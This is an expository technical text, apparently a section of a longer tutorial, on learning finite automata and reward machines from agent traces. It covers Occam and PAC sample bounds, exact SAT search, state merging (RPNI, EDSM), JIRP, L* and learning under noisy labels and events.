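These theorems are worst-case results, which rule out fast algorithms that succeed on every sample, or for every target and every trace distribution. The proofs use samples built from puzzles, graphs and encrypted messages, and they don't show that the traces of an ordinary task are hard to learn from. For a fixed number of states and symbols, even exhaustive search takes time proportional to the length of the sample, so the difficulty appears only as the automaton or its alphabet grows. The theorems also apply only to learners that must use the traces they are given. Angluin proved that DFAs are learnable in polynomial time if the learner can ask for the label of any trace and for a counterexample to any automaton it proposes.

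A user with a fixed set of traces can still run a learner that has no worst-case guarantee. If it returns an automaton, the user can check whether the automaton fits in one pass through the sample. If it fits, the Occam bound for its size applies, whether or not a smaller consistent automaton exists. The hardness results mean the learner may run for too long or return an automaton so large that the bound is useless.

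## Learners that work in practice and the data they need

The two main ways to look for a small automaton consistent with a fixed set of traces are exact search and state merging. Exact search finds the smallest one but may take too long. State merging is fast, but the automaton it returns may be much larger than necessary.

### Exact search

An exact search checks whether any one-state automaton fits the sample, then any two-state automaton, and so on, and stops at the first fit. Unless the labels contradict each other, the search eventually stops, because an automaton that acts as a lookup table for the sample fits it. Each step usually uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for values of true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of conditions.

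The encoding starts from a prefix tree, which has one node for each distinct beginning of a recorded trace. The errand's first three traces were the success e c e e o and the failures e e c and c e d, which give 11 nodes. To look for an automaton with n states, the solver assigns each node to one of n states under three conditions:

- Each node belongs to exactly one state.
- No state contains both a recorded success and a recorded failure.
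- If two nodes share a state, the nodes that follow them on the same symbol also share a state.

A one-state automaton violates the second condition. With two states, the solver sets 22 node-and-state variables and some transition variables, and finds an automaton that fits. The encoding grows with the sample. For 592 traces of 20 symbols, the tree can have about 9,800 nodes, so a four-state automaton can need about 39,000 node-and-state variables.

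This way of searching has a general guarantee, which ten Cate, Funk and colleagues (2023), in *SAT-Based PAC Learning of Description Logic Concepts*, proved under the name "bounded fitting". Their setting is description logic, a family of formal languages for defining classes of objects in a database, such as "people who have a child who is a doctor". The learner receives labelled objects and tries definitions of size 1, 2, 3 and so on until one fits. If the target definition has s symbols from a vocabulary Σ, the required number of examples is at most a constant times

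(1/ε) · log(1/ε) · log(1/δ) · log|Σ| · s.

The theorem doesn't cover automata, but its reasoning applies to them too. The target fits the sample, so the search never tries automata larger than the target. The 616 traces calculated earlier for an unknown number of states are therefore enough for a four-state target over four symbols.

Ten Cate and colleagues note that the search can try sizes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on instead of adding one state at a time. A five-state target could then lead to an eight-state automaton, which would raise the requirement from 810 traces to 1,449. They also prove that some other natural choices fail. For example, no polynomial number of examples is enough if the learner always returns the most specific definition that fits. The most specific automaton that fits a sample accepts only the recorded successes.

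None of this limits the running time. In the main case that ten Cate and colleagues study, each step is NP-complete, as is the corresponding step for automata. To show that an eight-state automaton is minimal, the search has to rule out every automaton with seven states. If the solver stops before settling the seven-state case but finds an eight-state automaton that fits the data, the user can still apply the eight-state bound.

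### How far exact search reaches

Dell'Erba, Li and Schewe (2024), in *DFAMiner*, measured the practical limit on random samples over two symbols. For each number of states N from 4 to 16, they generated 100 samples of 50N traces and allowed 20 minutes per sample. The two versions of their tool gave these results:

| States | Traces | Solved within 20 minutes | Mean time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
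| 4 | 200 | 100% | 0.02–0.03 |
| 10 | 500 | 100% | 17–18 |
| 12 | 600 | 100% | 144–162 |
| 13 | 650 | 97–99% | 390–419 |
| 14 | 700 | 69–76% | 810–861 |
| 15 | 750 | 34–37% | about 1,060 |
| 16 | 800 | 4–5% | about 1,165 |

Between 10 and 13 states, each additional state roughly triples the mean time, so a tool about three times as fast can handle roughly one more state. At 14 states, two older tools solved only 19% and 23% of the samples. If the traces are independent, 50 per state are enough to bound the error at about 10% for every size in the table (with δ = 0.01, as throughout unless stated otherwise). For 12 states, a 5% bound would need about 1,200 traces instead of 600.

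Much of the improvement comes from shrinking the prefix tree before the solver starts, by merging nodes that have the same label and the same possible continuations. This reduced a tree of 3,369,694 nodes to 747 on one family of highly regular samples, but the reduction was only about threefold on the random samples.

More labels per trace make it feasible to learn larger automata. *An $L^{\#}$ Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (2026) describes a benchmark in which each sample has 20 random strings of 30 symbols, with a label on every prefix. It reports that an exact method by Heule and Verwer solved every sample from automata with 4 to 21 states within 200 seconds. Such a sample has labels for at most 551 different strings but only 20 independent traces, so the Occam bound would be 53% for a consistent two-state automaton and over 100% for one with 21 states.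 A solver can therefore find a minimal automaton from a sample that is far too small to certify it.

A learner can also search for several small automata that must all accept a trace. *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples* (Meng, An and colleagues, 2025) adapts the smaller tree to this problem. This approach suits tasks that are lists of separate requirements, such as visiting both the coffee machine and the mail room. A single automaton needs four states for this task, while two two-state automata can record one visit each. Over four symbols there are 2²⁰ such pairs, compared with 2³⁶ four-state tables, so the required sample falls from 592 traces to 370 if the user fixes the class in advance.

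### State merging

State merging also starts from the prefix tree, but it merges nodes step by step and never undoes a merge. Two nodes are compatible if no recorded continuation leads from them to different labels. The learner merges compatible nodes until no merge is possible.

Take the 11-node tree for the errand's three traces, and merge the root (the empty trace) with the node e. The automaton has to stay deterministic, so this forces further merges. Both nodes have a transition on e, one leading to e and the other to e e, so e e must join them. These three nodes lead to c, e c and e e c when the agent picks up coffee, so those merge as well, and then so do c e and e c e. Six states remain:

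| Beginnings in the state | Recorded label |
|---|---|
| empty, e, e e | none |
| c, e c, e e c | failure |
| c e, e c e | none |
| e c e e | none |
| c e d | failure |
| e c e e o | success |

The merge is allowed because no state contains both labels. It is also correct, since an uneventful step leaves the agent in "start". But the sample did not test the merge, because no state received two labels that could have conflicted.

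In the next merge, the learner can wrongly combine the first two states, treating "start" and "has coffee" as the same. This also merges in the third and fourth states, again without a conflict. The failure c e d can then join them, because the combined state already contains a failure. Only the success has to stay separate. The result is the earlier two-state automaton, which waits for the first o and ignores whether the agent has coffee. One more failure, e o, would have blocked this merge by ending in the same state as the success e c e e o.

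### What state merging guarantees

The best-known version is RPNI, short for "regular positive and negative inference", which Oncina and García published in 1992. It builds its tree from the successes, tries merges in order of trace length, and rejects any merge that would make the automaton accept a recorded failure, so its output always fits the sample. Its running time is at most proportional to the total length of the sample times the square of the total length of the successes (Parekh and Honavar, 2001, *Learning DFA from Simple Examples*).

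RPNI also recovers the target exactly if the sample includes a characteristic set. Roughly, such a set contains a success that passes through each useful transition, and a pair of traces with different labels to tell apart any two states that the learner might confuse. For the errand, 17 traces are enough:

- the successes c o, c o c, c o d, c o e, c o o, c c o, c e o, e c o and o c o
- the failures c, e, o, c c, c e, e o, o o and the empty trace

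RPNI needs no example traces in which the agent breaks a decoration before a delivery. No successful trace contains this event, so the learned automaton has no transition for it and rejects the trace.

These 17 traces give an exact answer, while 616 random ones guarantee only an error of at most 5%. But the user can't know whether a sample includes a characteristic set without knowing the target. In the office, the set may be impossible to collect. If the agent always starts on an empty cell and the recording includes that cell, every trace begins with e, and 14 of the 17 never occur. RPNI might still find the right automaton from other traces, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

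For other samples, the size of RPNI's output has no useful bound. RPNI runs in polynomial time, so the hardness theorem of Chalermsook and colleagues implies that, unless P = NP, it isn't an Occam algorithm and its output on some samples is far larger than necessary.

### Certifying the output

The user can still calculate a bound from the number of states n that the learner actually returned. With k symbols and m traces, the error is at most

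(n ln 2 + kn ln n − ln((n − 1)!) + ln(n(n + 1)) + ln(1/δ)) / m.

This is the earlier bound for an unknown number of states, solved for the error. State merging often leaves some transitions blank, and the user should fill them in before counting the states, adding a rejecting state if necessary. With 1,000 traces over the errand's four symbols, the bound is 3.1% for four states, 5.1% for six, 12% for twelve and 22% for twenty.

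Testing on fresh traces can give a tighter bound. If an automaton correctly labels 90 traces that the learner never saw, its error is at most 5% at the same confidence, whatever its size. This is usually the better guarantee for a large automaton. The Occam theorem is still useful before training, because it gives a number of training traces sufficient for a learner that finds a small automaton. A test on fresh traces can only show afterwards that there were too few. Reusing the fresh traces weakens the test, so a user who plans to try ten automata on them should divide δ by ten, which raises the number of fresh traces needed from 90 to 135.

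### Experiments on random automata

State merging works much better on random problems than the worst-case theorems might suggest. In *Random DFA's Can Be Approximately Learned from Sparse Uniform Examples*, Lang (1992) chose both the target automaton and the training strings at random, and found that state merging could learn approximately correct automata. He used Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin's algorithm, whose guarantee requires every string up to some length, but his samples contained only a small part of those strings.

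Lang's learning curves later helped set the difficulty of Abbadingo One, a public competition described in *Results of the Abbadingo One DFA Learning Competition* (Lang, Pearlmutter and Price, 1998). The targets were random automata over two symbols with about 64, 128, 256 or 512 states, and a coin flip decided whether each state accepted. For the 64-state targets, the organisers drew the training strings uniformly from the 65,535 binary strings of at most 15 symbols. Participants had to label 1,800 other strings with at least 99% accuracy. The server reported only whether they had passed, so that they couldn't tune their programs to the test.

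To set the sample sizes, the organisers counted automata with the formula 2ⁿ · n²ⁿ/(n − 1)!, the same count that divides out the names of states. For n = 64 this is about 2⁵⁴². With fewer than 542 labelled strings, there are more automata than possible labellings, so the labels can't single out every target. At the other end, the organisers read from Lang's curves that the older algorithm needed about 4,456 strings, or 7% of the total. The official problems lay between these limits:

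| Target states | Sparse sample | Medium sample | Dense sample | Counting bound for 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1,521 (solved) | 2,499 (solved) | 3,478 (solved) | 38,000 |
| 128 | 4,382 (unsolved) | 7,553 (solved) | 10,723 (solved) | 84,400 |
| 256 | 11,255 (unsolved) | 19,834 (solved) | 28,413 (solved) | 186,000 |
| 512 | 32,500 (unsolved) | 60,000 (solved) | 87,500 (solved) | 407,000 |

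The last column uses ε = δ = 0.01 and the nominal number of states. The counting bound requires 4 to 25 times as many strings as the solved problems had. For a consistent 64-state automaton and 2,499 strings, the Occam theorem guarantees an error of at most 15%, while the winning entry had to get its test error below about 1%.

Learners probably need fewer strings than the counting bound requires partly because wrong automata are easy to rule out on random problems. The bound for 1% error must cover automata that are wrong on just over 1% of strings, which often classify a long series of training strings correctly. If every wrong automaton erred on half of all strings, about 550 training strings would be enough for 64 states. Real near misses have error rates between 1% and 50%, and the sample sizes that worked were also between the two estimates.

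### Choosing merges by evidence

According to the competition's website, Abbadingo One, the first problem was solved three days after the start. Hugues Juillé solved four of the easier ones with a computationally intensive parallel search. The larger problems were solved only after Rodney Price came up with evidence-driven state merging (EDSM), which always performs the merge that the most labels support. A merge that brings four matching labels together in one state scores three points, because the first label has nothing to be compared with. Both merges worked through above for the coffee traces score zero by this measure.

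Price reasoned that more data helps because it provides more comparisons that can expose a wrong merge. If each comparison has a 50% chance of exposing a wrong merge, ten comparisons will all miss it about once in a thousand times. A common version of the algorithm needs at most n(k − 1) + 1 merges for n states and k symbols, or 65 for 64 states and two symbols. With ten comparisons per merge, the probability that all 65 are correct is above 93%. On the 64-state problems, the best first merges had 19 supporting comparisons in the dense sample, 13 in the medium one and 5 in the sparse one. The method solved the first two problems and failed on the third.

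EDSM fails abruptly when it has too few strings. Lang and colleagues ran it on 100 new random problems of each kind. For automata with 64 states, the median error was 0.4% with 2,499 strings but about 48% with 1,521, hardly better than guessing. For 512 states, it rose from 0.04% with 60,000 strings to 50% with 32,500. One early wrong merge constrains all later merges, so they go wrong too.

The Occam theorem helps explain the failure in the sparse case. The target has about 64 states and fits the 1,521 strings, and with high probability any automaton of that size that fits them has an error of at most 25%. By the same counting argument, a consistent automaton with an error of 45% almost certainly has more than 135 states, so the failed runs must have returned automata more than twice the size of the target. The sample contained enough information for a lower error, but the learner didn't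 find a small automaton. Juillé eventually solved this problem by adding a search over EDSM's first few merges. The three larger sparse problems were still unsolved when the 1998 report appeared.

### Does the smaller automaton predict better?

Lang and colleagues tested this directly, but only for pairs of automata. They generated 1,000 random problems, each with about 64 states and 2,000 training strings, which is close to the limit of what EDSM can usually solve. They ran two versions of EDSM on each problem and kept the smaller automaton. A problem counted as solved if the automaton classified at least 99% of new strings correctly.

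| Method | Median accuracy | Problems solved out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin's algorithm | 53.7% | 26 |
| EDSM, faster version | 80.9% | 311 |
| EDSM, reference version | 93.4% | 379 |
| The smaller of the two EDSM outputs | 95.5% | 423 |

Choosing between the two versions' outputs by size solved 44 more problems than the better version alone. This is good evidence that size is a useful guide on random problems, but neither output had to be minimal, and the targets were about as small as the organisers had designed them to be. The result doesn't show that the smallest automaton is the best choice for tasks that people design.

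Soubki and Heinz (2023) ran state-merging algorithms, including RPNI and EDSM, on MLRegTest, a benchmark of formal languages. The algorithms did worse than the theory behind RPNI suggests they should. Soubki and Heinz highlight the length of the benchmark's shortest training strings. That could matter because RPNI's guarantee depends on having the right short strings, as the errand's 17 traces show.

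A sample may also have no single best automaton. *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata with Signed Examples* (Smiles, 2021) shows that some samples have several optimal models that share little or no information, where "optimal" means giving the shortest description of the data. This can happen even if the sample covers every path through the target. The Occam bound limits how often such models disagree. If two automata both fit the sample and each has an error of at most 5%, they disagree on at most 10% of new traces, but those may be the rare traces that matter to the user.

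### Theorems for friendlier cases

No theorem yet explains why EDSM does so well on random automata. The closest result is from 1993, when Freund, Kearns and others proved that automata with arbitrary transitions are approximately learnable if coin flips decide which states accept and the input strings are random. But their learner is given the label of every state it passes through, while an ordinary trace has only one label, at the end.

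In *Random DFAs are Efficiently PAC Learnable* (July 2009), Kontorovich claimed to remove the restriction on the strings, allowing them to come from any distribution. The targets again had arbitrary transitions and random accepting states. The claimed error was about n³/m, ignoring logarithmic factors, with a running time of about mn⁴. Kontorovich withdrew the paper 18 days later because Dana Angluin and Lev Reyzin had found a mistake in it.

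The withdrawal notice gives no details, but one step of the proof looks unjustified. The method combines many random automata through boosting, which repeatedly increases the weight of the strings that the combination still gets wrong. The proof averages over the target's random labels while holding the weights fixed, but in boosting the weights depend on those labels.

The question is still open. Fish and Reyzin (2017), in *Open Problem*, report that even for random DFAs and uniformly random strings, no known algorithm was faster than brute force and no significant lower bound was known. They show that a faster algorithm would follow from a conjecture about how soon two random walks on such an automaton meet. *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata* (2025) still lists a hardness result for random DFAs as an open problem. The task is easier when the learner also sees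 which state each string reaches. Angluin and Chen, in *Learning a Random DFA from Uniform Strings and State Information*, give an algorithm with an error guarantee for this case, but traces from a task of unknown structure don't include that information.

Parekh and Honavar instead change the distribution of the traces to the universal distribution, which gives a trace a probability of about 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it, so regular traces are much more likely than irregular ones. Their first theorem covers n-state automata that a program of about log n bits can print. Automata with many states but a simple rule, such as the errand with a deadline, are likely to qualify.

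The proof relies on RPNI, which recovers such an automaton exactly from any sample that includes a characteristic set of at most about n² traces. A short program can print any one of these traces, because it only needs to generate the automaton and pick out the trace by its position in the set. Each trace therefore has probability at least 1/n^a under the universal distribution, for some constant a, so a number of draws polynomial in n includes the whole set with probability at least 1 − δ. The constant a could be large, however, and no program can compute the universal distribution, so nobody can draw a sample from it exactly.

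Their second theorem covers all DFAs but requires a more helpful distribution, in which a trace is likely if it is easy to describe once the target is known. This resembles a teacher choosing good examples. They acknowledge that it also allows a kind of cheating. A string that encodes the target automaton is easy to describe in this sense, so it is likely to appear in the sample. A learner could decode every string as an automaton and return the first one that fits all the labels. Parekh and Honavar point out that this would be faster than their own method, which uses RPNI and doesn't depend on finding the answer in the sample.

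## Traces collected by a reinforcement-learning agent

A reinforcement-learning agent produces its own traces, and nobody selects them to help the learner. The Occam bound assumes that the traces are independent draws from one distribution D, that the learner fits all of them, and that the labels are correct. Ordinary training can violate each of these assumptions, though some violations are easy to fix.

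### A policy that keeps changing

Early in training, the coffee agent wanders and often reaches the office without coffee. Later it goes straight to the coffee machine. Each episode i therefore has its own trace distribution Dᵢ, which depends on what the agent learned from earlier episodes.

A version of the theorem survives this. Let errᵢ(h) be the error of automaton h under Dᵢ. Imagine a gambler who starts with one coin and stakes everything, at fair odds, on h labelling the next trace correctly. If h does, the gambler's money grows by a factor of 1/(1 − errᵢ(h)). Otherwise the gambler loses it all. The expected amount stays at one coin however the policy changes, so the chance of ending with at least |H|/δ coins is at most δ/|H|. If h fits all m traces, the gambler has at least e^(err₁(h) + … + errₘ(h)) coins. By the union bound over H, with probability at least 1 − δ every automaton in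 H that fits all the traces satisfies

(err₁(h) + … + errₘ(h)) / m ≤ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / m.

The right-hand side is the ordinary bound, but the left-hand side is the error averaged over all the policies that produced the data. For a four-state automaton that fits 592 traces, this average is at most 5%. If the final policy produced only the last 59 traces, the automaton's error under that policy could still be about 50%.

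Later traces may also contain little information. Parac and colleagues point out that a policy that exploits the current machine produces traces concentrated on near-optimal paths. The agent may complete the task by only one route and stop producing the failures and unfinished episodes that the learner needs. Parac and colleagues add artificial traces, which they build by listing the paths through the current machine and leaving out steps in every possible way. These traces help preserve what the learner had already found, but they can't count towards m because their labels come from the machine itself.

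### Episodes that depend on each other

Even a fixed policy produces dependent traces if something carries over from one episode to the next. Suppose the office has two layouts, and an automaton mislabels every trace from the second and none from the first. After each episode, the layout stays the same with probability 0.9. Otherwise it is redrawn at random, with a 10% chance of the second layout. The automaton's long-run error is 0.10, but the chance that it labels 50 consecutive traces correctly is 0.9 × 0.99⁴⁹, or 55%. With independent traces the chance would be 0.5%, and here it takes about 515 episodes to fall that low.

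The gambler's bound still holds in this example, but it applies to the chance of a mistake in the next episode given everything so far. In the first layout this chance is only 1%, so its average can be low even though the long-run error is 10%.

In 1990, David Aldous and Umesh Vazirani extended Valiant's model to examples generated by a Markov chain, in which each example depends on the past only through the one before it. In a simulator, a simpler solution is to reset the environment, the layout and the agent's memory before every episode, which makes episodes under a fixed policy independent. If a reset is impossible, the user can keep only widely spaced episodes. In the example, the chance that the layout is not redrawn in 50 episodes is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

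### What JIRP keeps and discards

JIRP (joint inference of reward machines and policies), the method of Xu and colleagues that infers a machine during training, repeats four steps:

1. The agent runs an episode. It has a separate table of action values for each state of the current machine, and the machine's state determines which table it uses.
2. JIRP compares the rewards the agent received with those the machine outputs for the same events.
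3. If they agree, JIRP discards the trace. If they differ, it adds the trace to the sample as a counterexample.
4. After a counterexample, JIRP infers a smallest machine that fits the sample, resets the action values and continues.

Suppose the first machine for the errand always outputs 0. The traces o, e o and d all earn 0, as the machine predicts, so JIRP discards them. Then c o earns 0 followed by 1 and becomes the only trace in the sample. A smallest machine that fits it has one state and outputs 1 on every o. That machine contradicts the discarded trace o, but JIRP detects the mistake only when the agent next reaches the office without coffee.

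If JIRP has run 2,000 episodes and kept 12 counterexamples, neither number can serve as m in the Occam bound. JIRP kept each of the 12 traces only because an earlier machine got it wrong, so they are not a random sample from the agent's trace distribution. The number 2,000 fails because the current machine has to fit only those 12 traces and may not fit the rest.

The learner can fix this by storing every trace and checking each new machine against all of them, adding any trace the machine gets wrong to the small sample that the solver uses. Once a machine fits all 2,000 traces, the bound on the average error applies with m = 2,000. For a three-state machine with two rewards and four symbols, that bound is 1.3% if the user fixed the class in advance.

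### What JIRP's convergence theorem promises

Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, JIRP eventually settles on a machine that outputs the correct rewards for every attainable sequence of events, meaning every sequence that the environment can produce. The agent's policy then converges to an optimal one. Besides a minimal machine at each round, the theorem requires that the agent always has some chance of trying every available action, and that episodes last at least

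2^(M+1) · (A + 1) − 1

steps, where M is the number of states in the environment and A is the number of states in the true reward machine.

The proof first shows that JIRP eventually stops revising its machine. The true machine fits every possible sample, so a smallest fitting machine never has more than A states. Each new machine fits all the traces that earlier machines failed to fit, so JIRP cannot return to a machine it has discarded. Only finitely many machines have at most A states and a given set of rewards, so the revisions must end.

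Xu and colleagues show that if the final machine were wrong about any attainable sequence, it would also be wrong about one no longer than the required episode. Their proof combines the final machine and the true machine with an automaton that recognises the attainable sequences and has at most 2^M states. An agent that keeps exploring eventually produces such a sequence, which would cause another revision, so the final machine must be right about every attainable sequence.

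For an office with 108 cells and a three-state machine, the formula requires episodes of about 2.6 × 10³³ steps, but the office experiments used episodes of 1,000 steps. The theorem therefore doesn't cover these experiments, although shorter episodes may well be enough because the formula covers the worst case. The experiments also used a fast variant of RPNI instead of exact search, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails for that variant. The agent still learned an optimal policy for the office tasks within 150,000 steps, while two baselines reached only 60% of the optimal reward within 200,000 steps.

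The theorem doesn't bound how long convergence takes. If an agent explores on 10% of its steps and has four actions, it may take a particular action with probability 2.5%. A specific ten-step detour could then have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶, and the machine may stay wrong about it for longer than anyone could run the experiment. A PAC guarantee allows this mistake because the detour adds almost nothing to the error. The guarantee is weaker than correctness on every attainable sequence, but it gives a number of traces after which the user can stop.

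### Testing on fresh traces

The test with 90 fresh traces certifies an error of at most 5% even if the training traces were dependent or selected. The user has to freeze the automaton and the policy, including its exploration rate, and then record new independent episodes. The test must include every new episode, even those that ran out of time.

A test on 90 traces fails if there is a single mistake. A user who expects a few mistakes can plan a longer test, with 130 traces and at most one mistake or 165 traces and at most two, but has to choose the plan before seeing the results. The certificate applies only to the frozen policy and may no longer hold after further training.

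If the automaton fails, the learner can revise it and the user can test again. Each test is another chance for a faulty automaton to pass by luck. Dana Angluin solved this problem in 1987 by allowing the i-th test a failure probability of δ/2ⁱ, so that all the tests together have at most δ. An automaton with error above ε passes a test of q fresh traces with probability at most e^(−εq). Requiring this to be at most δ/2ⁱ gives

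q ≥ (ln(1/δ) + i ln 2) / ε.

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the first three tests need 106, 120 and 134 traces, and the tenth needs 231. If the user expects many revisions, failure probabilities of δ/(i(i + 1)) are better because they reduce the twentieth test from 370 traces to 213.

The same formula gives JIRP a stopping rule. The user counts the episodes since JIRP adopted its i-th machine and stops after q in a row without a contradiction. If the policy was still changing, the machine's average error over those episodes is at most ε, by the gambler's argument.

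### Learning by asking questions

Angluin introduced these tests as part of L*, her algorithm for learning a DFA from the labels of traces it chooses (membership queries) and counterexamples to automata it proposes (equivalence queries). In practice, answering an equivalence query requires already knowing the target, so the learner tests the proposed automaton on random traces instead.

L* keeps a table with a row for each beginning of a trace and a column for each continuation. Each cell contains the label of the beginning followed by the continuation. Beginnings with identical rows share a state. For the errand, L* could proceed as follows:

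- It starts with the empty trace and the four one-symbol traces, all failures. It proposes an automaton with one rejecting state, and the first test finds the success c o.
- The empty trace and c have had the same label so far, but adding o to them gives a failure and a success. L* adds a column for o and now has three states, for "start", "has coffee" and "done". A decoration leads back to "start" because no column separates d from the empty trace.
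- The second test finds d c o, which the three-state automaton wrongly accepts. L* adds a column for the continuation c o and obtains the fourth state.

| Beginning | Nothing added | Add o | Add c o |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | failure | failure | success |
| c | failure | success | success |
| c o | success | success | success |
| d | failure | failure | failure |

In this run, L* queries the labels of 63 different traces, and its three tests use at most 360 random traces. For a target with n states, L* makes at most n equivalence queries, and its running time is polynomial in n and the length of the longest counterexample.

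The tests can miss rare mistakes. If traces such as d c o make up 2% of episodes, the second test has about a 9% chance of passing the three-state automaton. This is within the PAC guarantee, because the automaton's error is then only 2%.

An agent may have trouble answering L*'s membership queries. To find the label of d c o, it has to break a decoration on purpose and then deliver coffee. If every recording begins with an empty cell, the agent can't produce c o, and L* would have to work with traces that begin with e. L* is better suited to a simulator that can create any sequence of events than to a fixed set of recordings.

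### Errors in the record

If some labels are wrong, perhaps no small automaton fits the sample exactly. The user then has to accept some mistakes on the sample and estimate how many to expect on new traces. By Hoeffding's inequality, the fraction of mistakes among m independent traces differs from the true rate by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2ε²m). Applying the union bound to all automata in H gives

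m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²).

For the errand's four-state tables this is about 6,050 traces, compared with 592 for a perfect fit. With ε = 0.01 it is about 151,000, compared with 2,956. A perfect fit needs fewer traces because one mistake rules out an automaton, while telling a 10% mistake rate from a 15% rate takes enough traces to average out chance fluctuations.

This bound concerns disagreement with the recorded labels. If a random 10% of labels are wrong, the correct automaton disagrees with 10% of all the labels, and an automaton with an error of 5% disagrees with 14%. To tell the two automata apart reliably, the user has to estimate each disagreement rate to within two percentage points, which takes about 37,800 traces. A 1988 theorem by Angluin and Philip Laird gives the same figure.

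#### Noisy rewards

A reward can also vary at random while the events are recorded correctly. In the "mining" task of *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, an agent finds equipment, collects gold or platinum and takes it to a market where prices fluctuate. A stochastic reward machine outputs a probability distribution over rewards on each transition. The learner is given a bound on the noise in advance, and a machine fits a trace if every observed reward is within that bound of the mean the machine gives.

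When a trace contradicts the current machine, the learner first tries to shift the mean rewards without changing the states or transitions. If this doesn't work, it searches for a smallest machine that fits the sample. The learner converges to a machine with the correct mean rewards, provided the noise can't cause one reward to be mistaken for another.

The experiments ran this learner, JIRP, and a baseline that replays each counterexample and averages the rewards ten times each. On the mining task, the new learner reached an optimal policy faster than the baseline, while JIRP kept inferring larger machines until it ran out of time. In a second task, growing and selling crops, the agent rarely sees the same sequence of events twice. The new learner again found an optimal policy, but the baseline got stuck collecting its five samples per counterexample, and JIRP timed out. Without noise, all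 three did equally well.

The smaller sample size also applies when the tolerance is known. A machine counts as wrong about a trace if any reward falls outside the tolerance. The true machine is then never wrong, so the 1/ε bound applies again if the user lists the possible mean rewards beforehand. With ten listed values, four states and four symbols, the sample size is 1,273 traces, as before.

But a machine can be right in this sense and still give very inaccurate rewards. In one of the paper's examples, one event earns between 0 and 1 and another earns between 10 and 100, so the tolerance is 45. A machine that puts the first event's mean anywhere from −44 to 45 fits every trace. The learner therefore stores all its traces and re-estimates the means from them after each revision.

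#### Noisy events

Sensor errors change the symbols of a trace instead of its label. Suppose the agent has one sensor each for coffee, the office and decorations, and each reading is correct with probability 0.99. A 20-step trace then has a 45% chance of containing at least one wrong reading.

*Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent that doesn't know which cells contain which marks. The agent keeps a probability for each possible mark, updates it from sensor readings, and treats a mark as real if its probability is at least one half. In the paper's ten-cell example, the estimated map has an obstacle on the coffee cell and shows the office in three places instead of one. No reward machine can reproduce the rewards using this map, because the real office and the false ones have the same symbol.

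The algorithm improves the map and the machine together. It provably finds an equivalent machine and a successful policy in the limit if episodes are long enough and the estimated marks are eventually more likely than not to match the real ones. In experiments, it outperformed a version that never updates the map.

Parac and colleagues use the probabilities directly. In their example, the coffee sensor is 99% reliable, but because only two of the 108 cells have a coffee machine, a report of coffee is correct only 65% of the time. Their method, Prob-IRM, draws several plausible event sequences from each noisy trace and gives each sequence a penalty. It then searches for a machine that minimises the length of its rules plus the penalties of the sequences it gets wrong.

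A trace that contradicts the machine may be only a sensor error, so Prob-IRM doesn't revise the machine after every contradiction. It waits until the machine's predictions of how episodes end have been poor on average since the last revision, and it adopts a new machine only if the new one scores better than the current one. The method requires the outcome of each episode to be known with certainty.

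*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024), the first version of this work, found that agents trained this way did about as well in grid worlds as agents with handwritten reward machines. The 2026 version reports the same for environments with continuous positions, and better results than a neural network with memory.

Several sequences drawn from one noisy trace count as only one independent trace, and the machine doesn't have to fit all of them, so the noiseless Occam bound doesn't apply. A test on fresh traces still applies if the user sets a fixed rule for how the machine handles sensor readings and compares its verdicts with the known outcomes. The measured error then includes mistakes caused by the sensors. If the sensors alone cause wrong verdicts on far more than 5% of traces, even the correct machine will almost certainly fail the 90-trace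 test.

### From 2 states to 218

The size of the inferred machine can depend heavily on how the user prepares the traces. Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, study agents that see only part of their surroundings. In one of their examples, the agent can go up from a corridor into a locked room only if it has found a key, and it earns a reward for entering. The action "up" after the observation "corridor" therefore earns a reward only some of the time. To predict the reward, a reward machine has to remember whether the agent has found the key, although the key affects only whether the agent can move.

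Wu and colleagues therefore infer a second automaton, called a transition machine, which predicts the agent's next observation. They add the transition machine's current state to each observation and then infer the reward machine with a variant of RPNI. In the corridor, the reward machine's input then includes the information about the key.

They tested the effect of this step on a 25-by-25 grid:

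| Traces | Reward machine with the added input | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 states | 218 states |
| 10,000 | 2 states | 15 states |

The transition machine had seven states in all four cases. A single machine that tracks both kinds of information might need up to 7 × 2 = 14 states, so 15 is about the expected size without the added input. The 218 states probably result from early wrong merges, like the oversized automata that EDSM returned on sparse samples. As with RPNI, the algorithm is guaranteed to find the smallest machine only if the sample is informative enough.

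The Occam bound is useless for the 218-state machine because it exceeds 100%. With 1,000 traces, the bound is 141% even if we assume only two possible events, count only the transitions, and treat machines that differ only in their state names as the same. With four events, it is 376%. These machines also output a reward for each combination of observation and action, which would raise both figures.

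The count for the two-state machine must also include the seven-state machine that supplies its extra input, because that machine was inferred from the same traces. With four events, counting only the two machines' transitions, not their outputs, gives a bound of 6.4% for 1,000 independent traces. The same method gives 1.5% for the 15-state machine, but with ten times as many traces.

Adding the input moves part of the memory into another automaton without making the task simpler, but 7 + 2 states still take far fewer bits to describe than 218. An agent that used both automata learned an optimal policy for the grid. Wu and colleagues note that their method works only in deterministic environments and relies on high-quality traces.

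### Regular decision processes

Another line of research gives PAC guarantees for the agent's policy without searching for a smallest consistent automaton. A regular decision process is an environment in which the probabilities of the next observation and reward depend on the history only through the state of a finite automaton. Alessandro Ronca and Giuseppe De Giacomo showed in 2021 that an agent can learn a near-optimal policy for such an environment in polynomial time. The polynomial depends on the number of automaton states, the horizon and the required accuracy, as usual, but also on two properties of the environment:

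- how likely the agent is to reach each state while exploring
- how much the possible futures differ from one state to another.

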